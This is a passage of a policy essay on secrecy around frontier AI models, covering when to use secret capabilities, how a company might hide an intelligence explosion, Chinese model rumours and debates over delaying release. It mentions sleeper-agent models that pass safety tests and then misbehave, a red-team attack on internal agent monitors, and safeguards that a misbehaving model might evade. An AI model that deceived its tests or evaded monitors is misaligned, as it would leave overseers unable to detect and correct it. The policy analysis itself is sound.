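In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the holder of a secret should use it early if it will not last long anyway (low persistence, P) or if using it adds little risk of losing it (the chance that it survives use, S, is close to P). An AI model used for research meets both conditions.

Invented figures make the difference between research and attacks clearer. Suppose a company's lead lasts about six months on average, so that P is about 0.83 if each period is a month. Suppose also that the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that a gain next month counts for 99 per cent as much as the same gain today. T is again the lowest stakes at which the holder should act, and V is the value of holding the secret.

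| Use | S | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on foreign networks | 0.60 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Research that leaves no traces | 0.83 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Research that also extends the lead | 0.90 | −0.32 | 4.6 |

The holder should save the capability for fairly important attacks but use it for any research that brings a benefit. In the last row, S is higher than P because the company is more likely to stay ahead if it uses the model. The threshold is then negative, so the company should keep using the model even in a month when it costs more than it brings in. This result could not occur with a software flaw, because exploiting a flaw does not make it last longer.

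But the calculation leaves out harm from using the model, and an AI company may not know that its model is faulty. AI Frontiers describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built in 2024 to pass safety tests and then misbehave under particular conditions. If a company used such a model to train its successors, the fault could spread to them before anyone noticed. Wider use would leave more to repair. Many of the people harmed might also be outside the company, which need not count their losses when it calculates V.

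The model also gives a company no reason to hide what it is doing from regulators. It supports early use, and a company can use an AI model widely while telling officials about it. If competitors would catch up in six months whether or not the company published its test scores, keeping the scores secret would not raise P.

### Hiding an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their successors so quickly that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months or years. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain enormous economic and political power this way without outsiders noticing. Kokotajlo thinks the company's leaders might want secrecy because they expect a public backlash, worry that competitors would race harder, or fear that the government would shut them down.

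Large projects are usually hard to keep secret mainly because so many people work on them. A company could involve fewer people by giving most of the research to AI agents. It could run the agents on its own computers, record everything they wrote and delete their memories when they finished. The remaining staff could work in separate groups, with other AI systems checking their messages for leaks. The company could raise money by selling weaker models, and its data centres would look the same from outside whether they were serving customers or doing secret research.

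An employee who tried to warn the public might not be believed, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. To be credible, the employee would probably need records of what the models had done, or enough internal correspondence to make forgery unlikely.

The project could still become known in other ways. Investors would want to know what they were paying for, foreign spies might infiltrate the company, and analysts could notice that it had far more computing power than its customers seemed to need. A forum discussion, *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, includes the argument that no government could secretly build its own equivalent of the leading models, because the computers, experts and spending would be too hard to hide. This argument is persuasive for a new government project but weaker for an AI company, which already has all three openly and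 would only have to hide what it was using them for.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 suggests that partial secrecy is more likely than complete secrecy. The company let METR publish scores for models that customers could not use, but its public risk report in August understated how quickly its work was speeding up. Outsiders might therefore know that an intelligence explosion was possible, or even under way, but badly misjudge its speed.

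### A Chinese model known only by rumour

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes three ways Beijing might handle China's first model as capable as Mythos. Beijing might let the developer release the model as usual, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep the model inside laboratories and ministries, in which case everyone else would hear only rumours of what it could do.

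Some evidence supports each possibility. Chinese companies have released many of their best models openly, and Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech in July 2026. But he also called for monitoring and emergency plans, and Reuters reported that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

A model could stay out of public view without anyone planning it. In ChinaTalk's story about giving ministries access first, officials keep testing the model because nobody wants the blame if something goes wrong after its release. They approve the release only when American models pull further ahead.

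An American official who heard rumours of such a model would know about as much as a Soviet officer who read about stealth in *Aviation Week* in 1975. But he would be better prepared, because the United States already had Mythos and could use it to test what a similar model might do to American networks. The rumours would be much more alarming if the Chinese model were ahead of anything in the United States, because he would have nothing comparable to test.

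### Should developers delay, guard or publish?

The argument for delaying public access is simplest in cybersecurity. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2* describes the restricted release of Mythos as an attempt to give defenders a head start. AI Frontiers proposed this kind of "adaptation buffer" in 2025. With early access, a few well-chosen partners can protect many people.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company was deciding whose systems to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and will miss things, and people who depend on a hospital or power grid have no say in its choices. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* similarly argues that restricting access helps defenders but gives a few private actors power over threats that normally concern states.

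This objection applies more to who decides than to the delay itself, and letting a government decide would create other problems. In ChinaTalk's story, Chinese ministries use their early access to repair their own systems while the security service looks for flaws to exploit abroad. The NSA would also be tempted to use early access to find flaws it could exploit.

The Cipher Brief article focuses more on theft. China could use a stolen model for military hacking, or distil it into cheaper models and so avoid some of the effects of American limits on chip sales. The article argues that intelligence agencies should warn developers about spies and help protect their systems. Better security is hard to argue against, but a company can guard a model closely without hiding that it exists. Westwick cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report, which concluded that the United States would stay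 ahead more effectively through progress than through secrecy. The report advised the government to build "high walls around narrow areas". For an AI company, the narrow areas would be the model file and the research methods, while most test scores could be public.

Kokotajlo wants companies whose models pass a certain level to publish their best internal scores and a safety case, a detailed argument for why the company thinks its systems are safe. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. He used to think that openness would make companies race harder, but now believes that even with secrecy they will race about as hard and China will learn what they are doing. Stix and colleagues recommend disclosure only to selected staff and government agencies, along with a board to oversee internal use.

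The history of Enigma supports some kind of outside check, because the German navy's cipher office repeatedly judged its own cipher secure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example of such a check. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

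Disclosure also has risks. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run or push them to speed up their own research. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or even a misbehaving model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving the details to auditors and regulators. This seems more practical than Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 researchers. Press reports claimed that outsiders got into Mythos when only a few dozen organisations had access, and every extra account would be another way to copy the model's answers.

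The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, argues that delaying a model's release can itself be dangerous. If a company withholds a model but keeps using it for research, the gap between its internal and public models grows, so the public sees AI progress in sudden jumps and has less time to adapt. By the time the company considers releasing a really dangerous system, an earlier model with bad goals may already have shaped it. The essay recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. A footnote suggests that companies should release models able to automate most AI research before using them for that work.

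The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It treats faster AI research as possibly the greatest drawback of release, because competitors could use the model too. Companies are unlikely to follow the advice in the footnote voluntarily, since they would be giving competitors a research tool before using it themselves. The effect on public awareness is also uncertain. Mythos alarmed governments and security experts when almost none of them could use it, so announcing what a model can do raises some of the awareness that release would. But people then have to rely on the company's own description.

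### The secrets that never came out

Historians can study only the secrets that someone revealed, stole or discovered by accident. Suppose governments began ten secret programmes in 1980. Five became public within ten years, three became public after thirty, and two are still secret. A historian writing in 1995 would have known of only the first five and might have concluded that such secrets last less than a decade. Even today, historians would know of eight and miss the two that have lasted longest.

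Studies of stealth can miss programs that are still secret. A 1995 study of American stealth aircraft would have left out Tacit Blue, because the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1996.

The known cases may also make secret advantages look more useful than they usually are. Winterbotham wrote a memoir about Ultra, and Rich wrote one about the F-117, because they were proud of those projects. People have less reason to write about a secret that achieved nothing, and officials have less reason to release the files on it.

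Using mathematical models, as Jensen did, does not entirely avoid the problem. Anyone who applies the timing model still has to estimate P and S, mostly from attacks that somebody detected. A government might have used an exploit for ten years without being caught, and leaving out such cases makes S look lower than it is.

The record of unreleased AI models has the same weakness. Outsiders know about models that a company announced, leaked by accident or showed to an evaluator. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra reached outside users after gaps of four to six weeks, but their developers had decided to share them, so we can infer little from those gaps about how long a company could keep a model secret if it never meant to mention it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If companies followed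 a fixed schedule, and someone checked that they left nothing out, researchers would have a sample that did not depend on what each company chose to announce.
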